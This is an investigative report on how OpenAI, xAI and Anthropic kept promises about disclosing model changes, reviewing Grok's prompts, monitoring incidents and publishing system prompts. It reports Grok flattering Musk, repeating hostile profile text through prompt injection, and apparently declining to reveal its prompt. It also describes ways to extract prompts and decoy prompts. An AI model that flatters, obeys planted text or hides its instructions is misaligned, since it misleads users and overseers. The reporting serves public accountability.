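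OpenAI did worst on disclosing limitations. It published lists of them for a voice upgrade on June 7, 2025, o3-pro on June 10 and a search upgrade on June 13. In the voice list, it acknowledged that users might hear odd changes in pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling advertisements or background music. Neither log has a headed list of limitations for any later model update. OpenAI may have put limitations in the longer launch posts for big releases, and its GPT-5 system card did report several regressions, but the promise was specifically about incremental updates. The notes of February 10, March 16 and June 24, 2026 describe only improvements.

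### GPT-4o disappears and comes back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In that day's release note, OpenAI called GPT-5 the new default and said it combined the best of the previous models. OpenAI didn't mention in the note that users would lose those models, although in the same set of notes it gave 30 days' notice that it would retire an older voice mode.

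A spokesperson was clearer with the press. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* quotes the company as saying GPT-5 would replace all other models as soon as a user had access to it. The next day, after complaints, Sam Altman said OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for some users and admitted the launch had been "more bumpy than we hoped for". On August 12, OpenAI announced GPT-4o was back for all paying users.

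OpenAI told people about GPT-5 but left the removal of GPT-4o out of the notes where users would look for it. For users attached to GPT-4o, the removal was the most important part of the update. The promise doesn't mention removals, so the omission may not have broken it, but the promise could be read strictly to cover them, since taking away a model someone uses every day is a bigger change than any adjustment to its tone.

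OpenAI later gave better warning of changes. It retired GPT-4o for good on February 13, 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. It gave a month's notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. In June 2026, it said that models would generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor came out. In November, it gave a month's notice that it would end the Advanced and Standard voice modes.

### A warmer GPT-5

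Eight days after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI changed the model's personality because users had found it too reserved. OpenAI had made its promise for a case very much like this one, a small shift in tone toward pleasing people in the default model of a product with hundreds of millions of users. This time it announced the change the same day, explained the reason, and gave examples of what users would notice, such as "Good question" or "Great start". It also wrote that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

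That is far more than users learned in April, and it gave them something specific to watch for. But OpenAI published no scores with the claim, so readers could not check the results of the sycophancy tests. OpenAI also never added the announcement to its log for models. Still, this is the best example of OpenAI keeping its promise to give notice of changes.

### Messages sent to a different model

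In late September 2025, subscribers complained that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they hadn't chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), self-published by a user, dates the public discovery to September 27.

Nick Turley replied for OpenAI on September 28 in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He acknowledged the "strong reactions" and wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety system. When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system could pass a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

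The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already described this kind of switching in a blog post earlier in September, as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Turley's description covered far more conversations, since a person can discuss a divorce or a bereavement without being in acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* adds that users couldn't turn the system off and that it wasn't clear when it switched models. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* likewise warned that the model could change without the user noticing.

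Some users did see a label. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), one person quoted a help page about why "Used GPT-5" might appear in a chat. Another replied that the mobile app hid the switch and that OpenAI was switching models to save computing resources. That accusation rests on screenshots the user claimed to have, and nothing public confirms it. OpenAI did not add the switching to its release notes until October 3, six days after users had made it public, and there presented it as something it had already explained in the blog post.

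In May, OpenAI had also said it would try to communicate even subtle changes that could meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. Sending someone's message to a different model is such a change, although OpenAI could argue that it hadn't updated a model, only changed which one replied. OpenAI could have told users on the first day that the test had begun without revealing the exact triggers, which it had good reason to withhold because people could word their messages to avoid them. It has since been more open about the practice. When it removed another kind of automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, it noted that ChatGPT could still switch models for safety.

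### The thinking-time cut of January 2026

The clearest lapse came eight months after the promise. Paying ChatGPT users can choose how long its reasoning models think before answering. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced this time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also mistakenly reduced the time for Extended, the setting for people who want the model to think longer. On February 3, it reduced Standard again. Users first learned of these changes from the release notes on February 4, when OpenAI restored Extended to its earlier level.

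For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before without being told. OpenAI couldn't announce that mistake before noticing it, but it cut Standard and Light deliberately. The company published release notes on eight dates between the first cut and the second, on subjects such as better dictation and a new desktop app for programmers. It also knew that users cared about thinking time. In September 2025 it had announced a shorter default along with the control that let them choose a longer one. In the February note, OpenAI said it would continue to adjust these times but didn't promise to announce each adjustment.

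Thinking time is set in the software around the model, so OpenAI may not have counted this change as a model update either. The distinction hardly matters to users, because the model still does a different amount of work on the same question.

OpenAI partly kept its promise to give notice. It now announces most of the changes that outsiders know about, usually on the day and with a useful description of the new behaviour. It gave late notice of the o4-mini update, the safety switching and the January cut in thinking time, and it soon stopped listing limitations for small updates. OpenAI disclosed the o4-mini update when withdrawing it and the cut when correcting the Extended setting, while users exposed the switching. There may be more unannounced changes, because outsiders would not know about one that worked as OpenAI intended and that no user noticed.

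## xAI's promises of prompt review and a round-the-clock team for Grok

xAI's users also uncovered an unannounced change, in February 2025, because the company let them read Grok's system prompt. People on X, Musk's social network, spotted a new line that told Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the explanation that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, gave. An employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, dates the incident to February 2024 in its index, but the article it cites is Nolan's, from February 2025.

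xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". He was glad that xAI kept its prompts open, but an open prompt helps only after a bad edit has reached the public. VentureBeat quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. By Babuschkin's own account, one person just had. Nolan reports no promise to prevent a repeat.

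### The edit of May 14, 2025

Another unauthorised prompt edit followed three months later. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa, in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary and about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

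Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about white genocide. According to the news outlet Cheddar, she noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers usually vary widely. She concluded that someone had written the answer into the software.

The edit may have had wider effects. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed that reply to the same edit, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the edit caused the reply by telling Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general. The evidence for this is Grok's own description of its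 prompt, which could be fabricated.

xAI explained itself on Thursday night, nearly two days after the edit. It didn't name the person responsible. In the statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes, the company said that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". So xAI already had a review in May, and someone had found a way around it. It then made three promises:

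- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change
- to add checks so that employees can't modify the prompt without review
- to set up a "24/7 monitoring team" for incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems miss

xAI worded the last two promises loosely. It didn't describe the additional checks. One effective kind would be software that refuses to put a new prompt into service until a second person has approved it, because then no single employee could skip the review. For the monitoring team, xAI gave no start date and no limit on how long a response should take.

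### Sixteen hours in July

Less than eight weeks later, on July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users had said nothing to invite this. Late that Friday, xAI apologised and published an account of the cause, much of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

By this account, xAI updated upstream code, which affects what the model receives, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update restored a set of instructions that the company had retired. xAI then ran ablations, removing one part at a time to see what changed, and identified three lines that caused the problem. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.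 With these lines in place, Grok tended to match hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies, which puts the shutoff at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning. If that was between 6 a.m. and noon, the company took 7 to 13 hours to notice the problem and another 3 to 9 hours to stop it.

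The first figure is a little unfair to xAI, because the worst posts may have come late in the period and there may have been little to see overnight. But a round-the-clock team is most useful overnight, and xAI had recent experience of a fault that began at night, because the May edit went live while most of California was asleep.

The delay after xAI noticed is harder to excuse. Engineers needed the ablations to learn which lines caused the problem, but they could have paused the bot before running them. Perhaps nobody on duty had the authority to pause it, or the people who did took hours to decide. In the account Engadget quotes, xAI doesn't say who noticed the problem or mention the monitoring team. The team may not have existed yet, since in May xAI had said only that it was putting one in place.

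### Accident or decision

According to xAI, the May incident happened because a person got around the review, and the July incident happened because a software update accidentally changed Grok's instructions. In both incidents, Grok was responding to the public under instructions the company hadn't meant to use.

xAI could argue that July had no bearing on its promise about prompt edits, because this time someone had changed code and left the prompt alone. That reading is too narrow to be much use. The model receives one finished text, and it makes no difference to the result which file a line came from. xAI could have compared the finished text before and after each update and held back any update that altered it without approval. Such a check would have caught the July change. It would have caught the May edit too, provided that no employee could switch it off alone. xAI wrote that the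 update had incorporated the old instructions "unexpectedly", which suggests that nobody made the comparison.

On July 9, two days before the company's account, Musk put more of the blame on users than xAI later did, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, denies that the episode was an accident. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which the law firm filed on his behalf in a California court, attributes it to clumsy instructions that xAI wrote on purpose to overcome a possible bias in its Grok 4 models. Kim says he had warned his superiors about racial bias in Grok and that they reprogrammed it without fixing the underlying problem.

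Kim was studying Grok's political and racial bias that summer, so he may well have known how the instructions came about. He is also suing xAI for damages over his dismissal in September 2025, and no court has tested his claims. Parts of the public record fit his account. A few days before the incident, Musk had promoted an update that he said would significantly improve Grok's answers. On July 15, xAI restored an instruction to be "politically incorrect" that it had removed after the antisemitic posts. That doesn't disprove the deprecated-code explanation, but xAI clearly wanted Grok to follow an instruction similar to one of the three lines it had blamed.

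xAI's account reflects worse on its promise to review prompt changes than Kim's does. If Kim is right that the company chose the instructions deliberately, then presumably someone with authority approved them and no edit went unreviewed. If xAI is right that the instructions came back by accident, Grok's prompt changed without anyone reviewing the result.

The verdict on the promise to stop unreviewed edits is therefore "cannot be checked". In its account, xAI doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the July update or what had become of the additional checks. The company hasn't blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's best-known failures since then, which is weak evidence that the checks work.

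### Signs of a monitoring team

Some articles report xAI's promises as if the company had already kept them. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* says that xAI "added" checks to its review process. In August 2026, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* said that the company had introduced 24-hour monitoring after earlier incidents. Neither article gives any evidence beyond xAI's announcements.

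Job advertisements are better evidence, because a company has little reason to recruit for work it doesn't do. xAI advertised for a *Manager, Safety Operations* in Bastrop, Texas, to lead a team that monitors content and behaviour, acts on violations of xAI's terms of service and escalates cases as needed. The manager would work either Tuesday to Saturday or Sunday to Thursday. Two managers on those schedules would cover every day of the week, but the advertisement doesn't give the hours, so it doesn't prove that there is a night shift.

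The duties don't match the promise very well either. Safety Operations handles appeals, labels data and helps train Grok to enforce the company's rules. Much of that work concerns misconduct by users, whereas the promised team was supposed to step in when Grok misbehaved, including when xAI's own prompt was the cause. The same staff could do both jobs, but the advertisement doesn't mention faulty prompts or the power to switch Grok off. A copy of the xAI advertisement on another job site is marked as updated on May 27, 2026, a year after the promise, so it can't show who was watching Grok in July 2025.

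Other job advertisements describe more specialised work. *Member of Technical Staff*, for engineers working on the safety of Grok's image and video tools, lists real-time moderation and incident response among the duties. xAI has belonged to Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026 and is now called SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)* requires at least three years' experience in online child safety, criminal investigations or a similar field. These advertisements are evidence of a growing safety operation, but they don't establish that anyone monitors Grok's answers around the clock.

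Kim says in his lawsuit that he moved to xAI's AI safety team full-time in July 2025, after the antisemitic posts, and that most of the team left after his dismissal that September. He describes a group that studied bias and catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, which is different from watching live replies in shifts. His lawyers don't mention a 24/7 team in the complaint, but that proves little, because they had no reason to bring up a team that would have helped xAI's defence.

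### Praise for Musk in November 2025

Around the release of the Grok 4.1 model in November 2025, users found that Grok praised Musk to an absurd degree. It ranked him above Isaac Newton and Jesus Christ, as International Business Times UK recalls in another article on the August 2026 incident. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or questions worded to provoke a bad answer. According to the article, users did set out to get some of these replies. xAI could have tested Musk's explanation by asking Grok the same leading questions about other famous people. If Grok had flattered them just as much, his explanation would have been well supported.

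It isn't clear that a review of prompt changes could have prevented this. A company can also steer a chatbot by training the model, and the effects of training don't appear in the prompt. The Decoder had raised this problem in May 2025. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. When someone called for more openness about the other methods of control, Babuschkin replied "Good point". xAI's three promises that May dealt with prompts and monitoring and included no review of changes to training.

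### Images that the company chose to allow

At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. They would supply a picture of a real person, usually a woman or girl, and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok would then post the altered image publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

xAI didn't need a night shift to find out about this. Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*, recount that Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of someone in a bikini, and answered the result with "perfect". As reports about images of children multiplied, he warned that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences". On January 9, 2026, at least nine days after the trend began, xAI restricted image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after that.

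Lieff Cabraser (2026), the law firm that brought a class action for three victims, argues that the images resulted from how xAI designed Grok. It alleges that xAI deliberately built Grok to produce sexually explicit content and marketed a "Spicy Mode" to attract users. It also alleges that the system prompt included an instruction to assume "good intent" when a request contained words such as "teenage" or "girl". The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims.

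If the claim about the system prompt is correct, it shows a limit in what xAI promised after the South Africa incident. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but an instruction that the company itself wants will pass that review, however harmful it is. To stop it, xAI would have needed reviewers who could reject an instruction because of its likely effects and overrule the people responsible for the product. xAI had not promised to give reviewers those powers, so the image scandal doesn't count as a breach of its promise about prompt edits.

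The promise of a monitoring team applies more directly, since it covered incidents with Grok's answers, which include these images. Masnick and Bode report that police have arrested a number of people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. X was therefore detecting some illegal images. But a monitoring team can only enforce the limits the company has set, and xAI left the tool open to everyone for at least nine days.

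### The incidents of August 2026

In August 2026, users found that Grok would repeat the text of an X profile word for word when asked. They filled their profiles with false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination, and Grok posted them as replies. This is a simple form of prompt injection, in which someone controls a chatbot's output by planting text in material it will read. The attack worked without any change to Grok's system prompt, so a review of prompt edits would not have caught it.

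International Business Times UK reports that the offending posts were gone quickly, without specifying how long that took, and that X banned some of the accounts. It found no formal statement from xAI or Musk. The only explanation came in Grok's replies to users, which described the episode as a "prompt-injection glitch". Chatbots can't reliably explain their own faults, so this doesn't replace an account from the company. Later that month, some users received garbled replies. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes them to a technical glitch and reports that xAI said its services remained operational.

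The promise of a round-the-clock team also gets the verdict "cannot be checked". The quick deletions in August 2026 are consistent with a working team, but ordinary moderators at X could have made them, and the posts attacked the company's owner, which may have sped up their removal. The 16 hours in July 2025 count against xAI, but they don't show whether the team was slow, lacked authority or didn't exist. The July account is still the most useful evidence because it gives the time of the update and a rough time when xAI noticed the replies. If xAI published both times for every incident, along with when staff intervened, outsiders could judge whether anyone is on duty at night.

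## xAI's promise to publish Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and the files were online by May 16, the day after the company explained the "white genocide" incident. Outsiders can read these files, though they can't see xAI's review logs or staff rota. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that xAI would publish its prompts this way "from now on", and the Future of Life Institute likewise recorded a promise of regular updates, so the first upload fulfilled only part of the promise.

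### The grok-prompts repository

A repository is a project folder with a record of its changes. xAI named this one grok-prompts. The first files covered the Grok chat assistant and the bot that answers posts on X, as well as the Grok Explain button and DeepSearch, which researches questions online. GitHub stores each edit as a "commit", with a date and a comparison of the old and new wording. Readers can comment by opening an "issue", or propose an edit.

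xAI had promised that the public could give feedback on every change, and people used the opportunity. In late October 2025, the repository had 46 open issues and 25 open proposals for edits, according to xAI's GitHub page. xAI never promised to answer them.

Before May 2025, users could already see Grok's prompts by asking Grok to recite them, which is how people found the unapproved edit that February. But Grok could recite only the current text, and it could misquote it. A repository lets readers look up earlier versions of the instructions and see who changed them.

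### From a template to a prompt

Most of the files are Jinja2 templates. A template contains fixed sentences, blanks and conditions, and Grok's software turns it into a finished prompt when a conversation starts. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, a Chinese translation of the files from May 16, shows two of these conditions. Grok gets a sentence about searching the web and X unless a setting called "disable_search" is on, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations only if "enable_memory" is on.

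Two such switches allow four prompts, and ten independent switches would allow 1,024. Anyone can read all the possible sentences in the template, but they can't tell from it which switches xAI has turned on for a particular user.

On April 27, 2025, nearly three weeks before xAI published anything, phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, posted a finished system prompt obtained from Grok 3. Its opening lines closely match the template xAI later published. They include both the search sentence and the memory passage, so search and memory must have been on for that user. The user can't have copied the wording from the template, which wasn't public yet, so the match is good evidence that the template is genuine.

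It is evidence about one product in one month, though. A repository doesn't prove that the company's servers are running the text in it. A commit records when xAI published an edit, but xAI may have started using the new wording days earlier or never used it. Whoever makes a commit can also choose its date. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) arranged Anthropic's published prompts into a similar commit history and gave the commits invented dates to match the days of publication. He did so openly, to make the versions easier to compare, but a company could invent dates without disclosing it.

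Outsiders can test whether the published prompt matches the one Grok uses by extracting the prompt again, usually by getting the chatbot to repeat it piece by piece. An extracted prompt is more credible if several people get the same wording using different methods, since a model that was inventing the text would probably produce something different each time. Matching results still aren't proof, because a company could give the chatbot a decoy prompt to repeat.

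### The missing line of July 2025

xAI itself provided a better test when it quoted the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 8. Outsiders could now compare the company's own account of what Grok had received with the prompts it had published. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison looked for one of the quoted lines, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and did not find it anywhere in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that xAI's manual way of updating the repository was "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged the company to update the files automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

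Anyone who opened the repository on July 8 to find out why Grok was praising Hitler would have found a prompt without that line. A public prompt ought to be most useful in an emergency like this.

xAI does have a partial excuse. By its own account, the instructions were old ones that a software update had brought back by accident. If the company had retired that line before it created the repository in May, the line had no reason to be in the history, and xAI couldn't publish a change it didn't know it had made. Part of the restored text was also public already. Like the prompt that xAI published in May, it told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical". The mismatch is therefore poor evidence that xAI was hiding something. It is strong evidence that the repository was not a record of what Grok was told.

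Willison's remedy would have prevented the more ordinary problem of employees forgetting to upload a new version. It might not have revealed the July change, because the old instructions came from code outside the prompt file. An automatic copy of the unchanged file would have been as misleading as a manual one. To reveal the change, xAI would have had to publish the final text sent to the model, with the user's private information removed.

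### Did Grok 4 Heavy hide its prompt?

Willison's post began with a different complaint, which he later softened twice. An anonymous user had reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a slower version then available only on a $300-a-month plan, wouldn't show its system prompt. When asked whether the prompt told it to keep the text secret, it answered yes. Sometimes it began to recite the prompt and then stopped. This looked like a retreat by xAI, whose co-founder Igor Babuschkin had written in a since-deleted post that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected.

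In his first correction, Willison said a display fault might explain the missing text. The prompt seems to contain XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark off parts of a document, and the website may have failed to show text that included them. When another user asked Grok to write the tags with underscores, the prompt appeared. In a second correction, Willison said this text might instead be the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4, which Heavy could have found by searching the web. He thought it was impossible to tell because xAI revealed so little about how Heavy produced its answers.

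The episode doesn't establish that xAI hid anything, because Grok's "yes" is weak evidence. But if xAI had published Grok 4 Heavy's instructions, they would have settled the question quickly.

### The edits of July 15

xAI did better a few days after its account of the antisemitic posts. Willison (2025) describes two faults that the company found in Grok 4. When a user asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet, because it doesn't have one, and picked up a viral meme in which it was called "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought about something, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and adopted that view.

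xAI changed the prompts, explained why, and pointed readers to the edits on GitHub. It added a line instructing Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources, including posts on X, on questions about its own identity, and to avoid searching when answering them. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, and this edit also appears in the GitHub history.

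xAI kept its promise in this case. Readers could see the fault, the reason for the change and the exact new wording. Anyone who had asked Grok for its surname the week before could also easily test the edits by asking again. A different answer wouldn't prove that xAI was using the published sentence word for word, but it would be hard to explain if the company had changed nothing.

### What the repository covered by the end of 2025

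In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI "regularly releases the full text" of the system prompts used across its Grok products. It listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 on X and on Grok's website, Grok Explain and the X bot. It also listed short texts that xAI inserts before the instructions when outside programmers use its models through its API, which lets other software call a model. At the time, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading products.

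Even then, "regularly" was a generous description of how often xAI updated the published prompts. In late October, its GitHub page showed that the last update was on September 2, more than seven weeks earlier. That gap would break xAI's promise only if the company had changed Grok's prompts in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell whether it had.

The coverage was also incomplete. Grok can take on personas, each with its own instructions, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website was exposing these instructions. The personas included a romantic anime character called Ani, a therapist, and one told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. None of these is on the Institute's list. The public has a fairly strong interest in reading a prompt that tells a chatbot to spread conspiracy theories, and xAI's promise made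 no exception for personas.

### Using the files to examine a scandal

The published prompts were useful in January 2026, when X was filling with sexualised images that Grok had made of real women and children. Belanger read Grok's safety rules on GitHub for *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. The rules took precedence over Grok's other instructions and forbade helping anyone who clearly intended to create sexual material involving children. But they also included an instruction to assume "good intent", which the victims' lawyers later cited, so the public copy supports that part of their case.

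Belanger showed the rules to Alex Georges, whose company sells safeguards to AI developers. Georges objected that a ban on requests with clear intent is easy to get around, because a user can hide the intent. He added that an innocent request can produce an illegal image if the model has learned to associate certain phrases with young or scantily dressed people. Having the files allowed Georges to identify which sentence was wrong and explain why, when critics could otherwise have pointed only to the images.

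By then, xAI had not edited those safety rules for about two months.

### No edits after December

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, dates the repository's last update to December 2025. The *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a service that tracks software projects, is consistent with that date. On May 31 it listed the last commit as six months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive", though people had opened three new issues in the previous 30 days.

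Both pages also contain older, more flattering descriptions that would mislead a reader who stopped there. SourcePulse describes the repository as "actively updated" in its summary, and the Institute repeats its earlier sentence about regular releases in its index, just above the December date.

Belanger read the safety rules in January, after the last known edit, so in early June the published copy apparently still told Grok to assume good intent. Either xAI kept that instruction for five months after the image scandal, which would be a poor safety decision, or it changed the instruction without publishing the change, which would break the promise.

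The gap is wider for newer versions of Grok. The index lists files for Grok 3 and Grok 4 but none with a higher number, even though it assesses xAI on Grok 4.1. Tech Dev Notes (2026) recorded that programmers could use Grok 4.6 in GitHub's coding assistant by August 14, 2026. Outsiders have gone back to extracting prompts themselves. A popular collection that Trendshift tracks includes a Grok 4.2 prompt that has no counterpart among the files on the Institute's list. xAI may have reused the Grok 4 template for later versions, in which case it had less to publish. Comparing the extracted prompt with the Grok 4 file sentence by sentence would show whether it did.

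xAI hasn't stopped publishing prompts altogether. In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, its coding tool, could upload entire folders from their computers to xAI's servers. xAI switched the uploads off and soon released the tool's code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found the tool's main system prompt in the release, along with another for the helper agents it starts. The release was a single commit, however, so readers could see the current text but not how it had changed. xAI also put the code in a separate repository, and it covers a tool for programmers, while the promise of May 2025 followed a failure of the bot on X.

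xAI partly kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. It published genuine prompts within a day or so, and in July 2025 it used the repository well. But as of the latest dated checks, around the start of June 2026, the repository hadn't been edited for at least five months. xAI may have resumed updates since then, but readers couldn't find out from GitHub what instructions Grok was using that spring.

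### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic shared the system prompt for Claude 3 in March 2024 and began regularly publishing prompts for its apps that August. Neowin was therefore wrong to describe xAI's release in May 2025 as the first time a leading AI company had made such prompts public. No incident had forced Anthropic to publish its prompts, although it did commit to logging later changes.

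Anthropic's record since then is steadier. By the Future of Life Institute's count, Anthropic had published 25 entries for 13 models by June 2026, nine of them since the Institute's previous edition about half a year before. It has since added a prompt for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. One likely reason is that Anthropic publishes the prompts in its release notes, as Willison (2025) explains in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. Employees who launch a model therefore already have a document to update, while xAI's employees have to remember a separate folder.

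The regular entries let readers see small decisions. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic greatly expanded Claude's instructions on child safety and added a passage on eating disorders. It also dropped a rule against words such as "genuinely", presumably because the newer model no longer overused them.

But Anthropic's published prompt leaves out a lot of what Claude receives, including the descriptions of its tools, which tell the model what each tool does and how to use it. In April 2026, Willison got Claude to list 23 tools, for jobs such as searching the web, creating files and looking through past conversations. He thinks the descriptions are arguably more important than the published prompt for anyone who wants to make full use of Claude.

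Anthropic disclosed a larger omission in the autumn. In late November 2026, its *System prompts* stated that the company publishes one version of the prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats run on unpublished versions. A copy of the page from October 27 lacks this statement. Anthropic may have begun using several versions that autumn, or it may have been using them for longer without telling readers.

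| | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Regular publication began | May 2025, after an incident | August 2024, without one |
| What it publishes | Templates for the chat assistant, the X bot and Grok Explain, and text added for API customers | One version of the prompt for Claude's apps |
| Known gaps | Personas; no listed file for a version later than Grok 4 | Tool descriptions; versions for other chats, including those with web search on |
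| Latest known material | December 2025, as of early June 2026 | Prompt for a model released in July 2026 |

At its best, xAI's repository disclosed more about each model than Anthropic does. Its templates showed the conditions for including sentences as well as the sentences themselves, and it covered text that programmers using the API would otherwise never see. Anthropic has kept publishing its prompts, though, and a partial prompt for the current model is usually more useful for working out why a chatbot is misbehaving today than a complete prompt for a model the company has already replaced.

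In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. He had written about xAI's repository nine months earlier but didn't explain why he left it out. When he made this claim, xAI hadn't edited the repository for at least three months.

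## Anthropic's promise of more sensitive quality tests for Claude

Anthropic has twice published a postmortem because Claude was giving worse answers than usual. In September 2025 it traced the problem to three faults in how it runs its models and promised better tests. In April 2026 it admitted that three changes had lowered the quality of Claude Code, its programming tool, and that its tests had missed the problem at first. The second postmortem helps show whether Anthropic kept the promises it made in the first, although the 2026 faults arose in a different part of the product.

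### The three faults of 2025

The earliest fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) of one million tokens (words or parts of words). On August 5, its systems began sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, which gave worse answers to them. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of work across servers, and accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

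A user who reached the wrong server also tended to stay on it for follow-up questions. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one misrouted message. Some of them had many, while most users had none, so users' reports online contradicted one another.

Another fault corrupted Claude's output. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one from the likelier candidates. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, according to Willison. Sonnet 4 had the problem until September 2.

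The remaining fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. Its models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. For example, hypothetical probabilities of 0.2503 and 0.2497 both round to 0.25 in 16 bits, so a 16-bit step could treat two tokens as equally probable while a 32-bit step ranked one above the other. Anthropic added a workaround.

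On August 26, 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code and, believing that it had removed the cause, deleted the workaround. That exposed a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests a server handled together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two other models, and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

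### Why the existing tests missed them

Anthropic was already running benchmarks and spot checks and releasing changes to small groups first, but it gives several reasons why this wasn't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still answer a test question correctly after a bad token. The company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read to find examples. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

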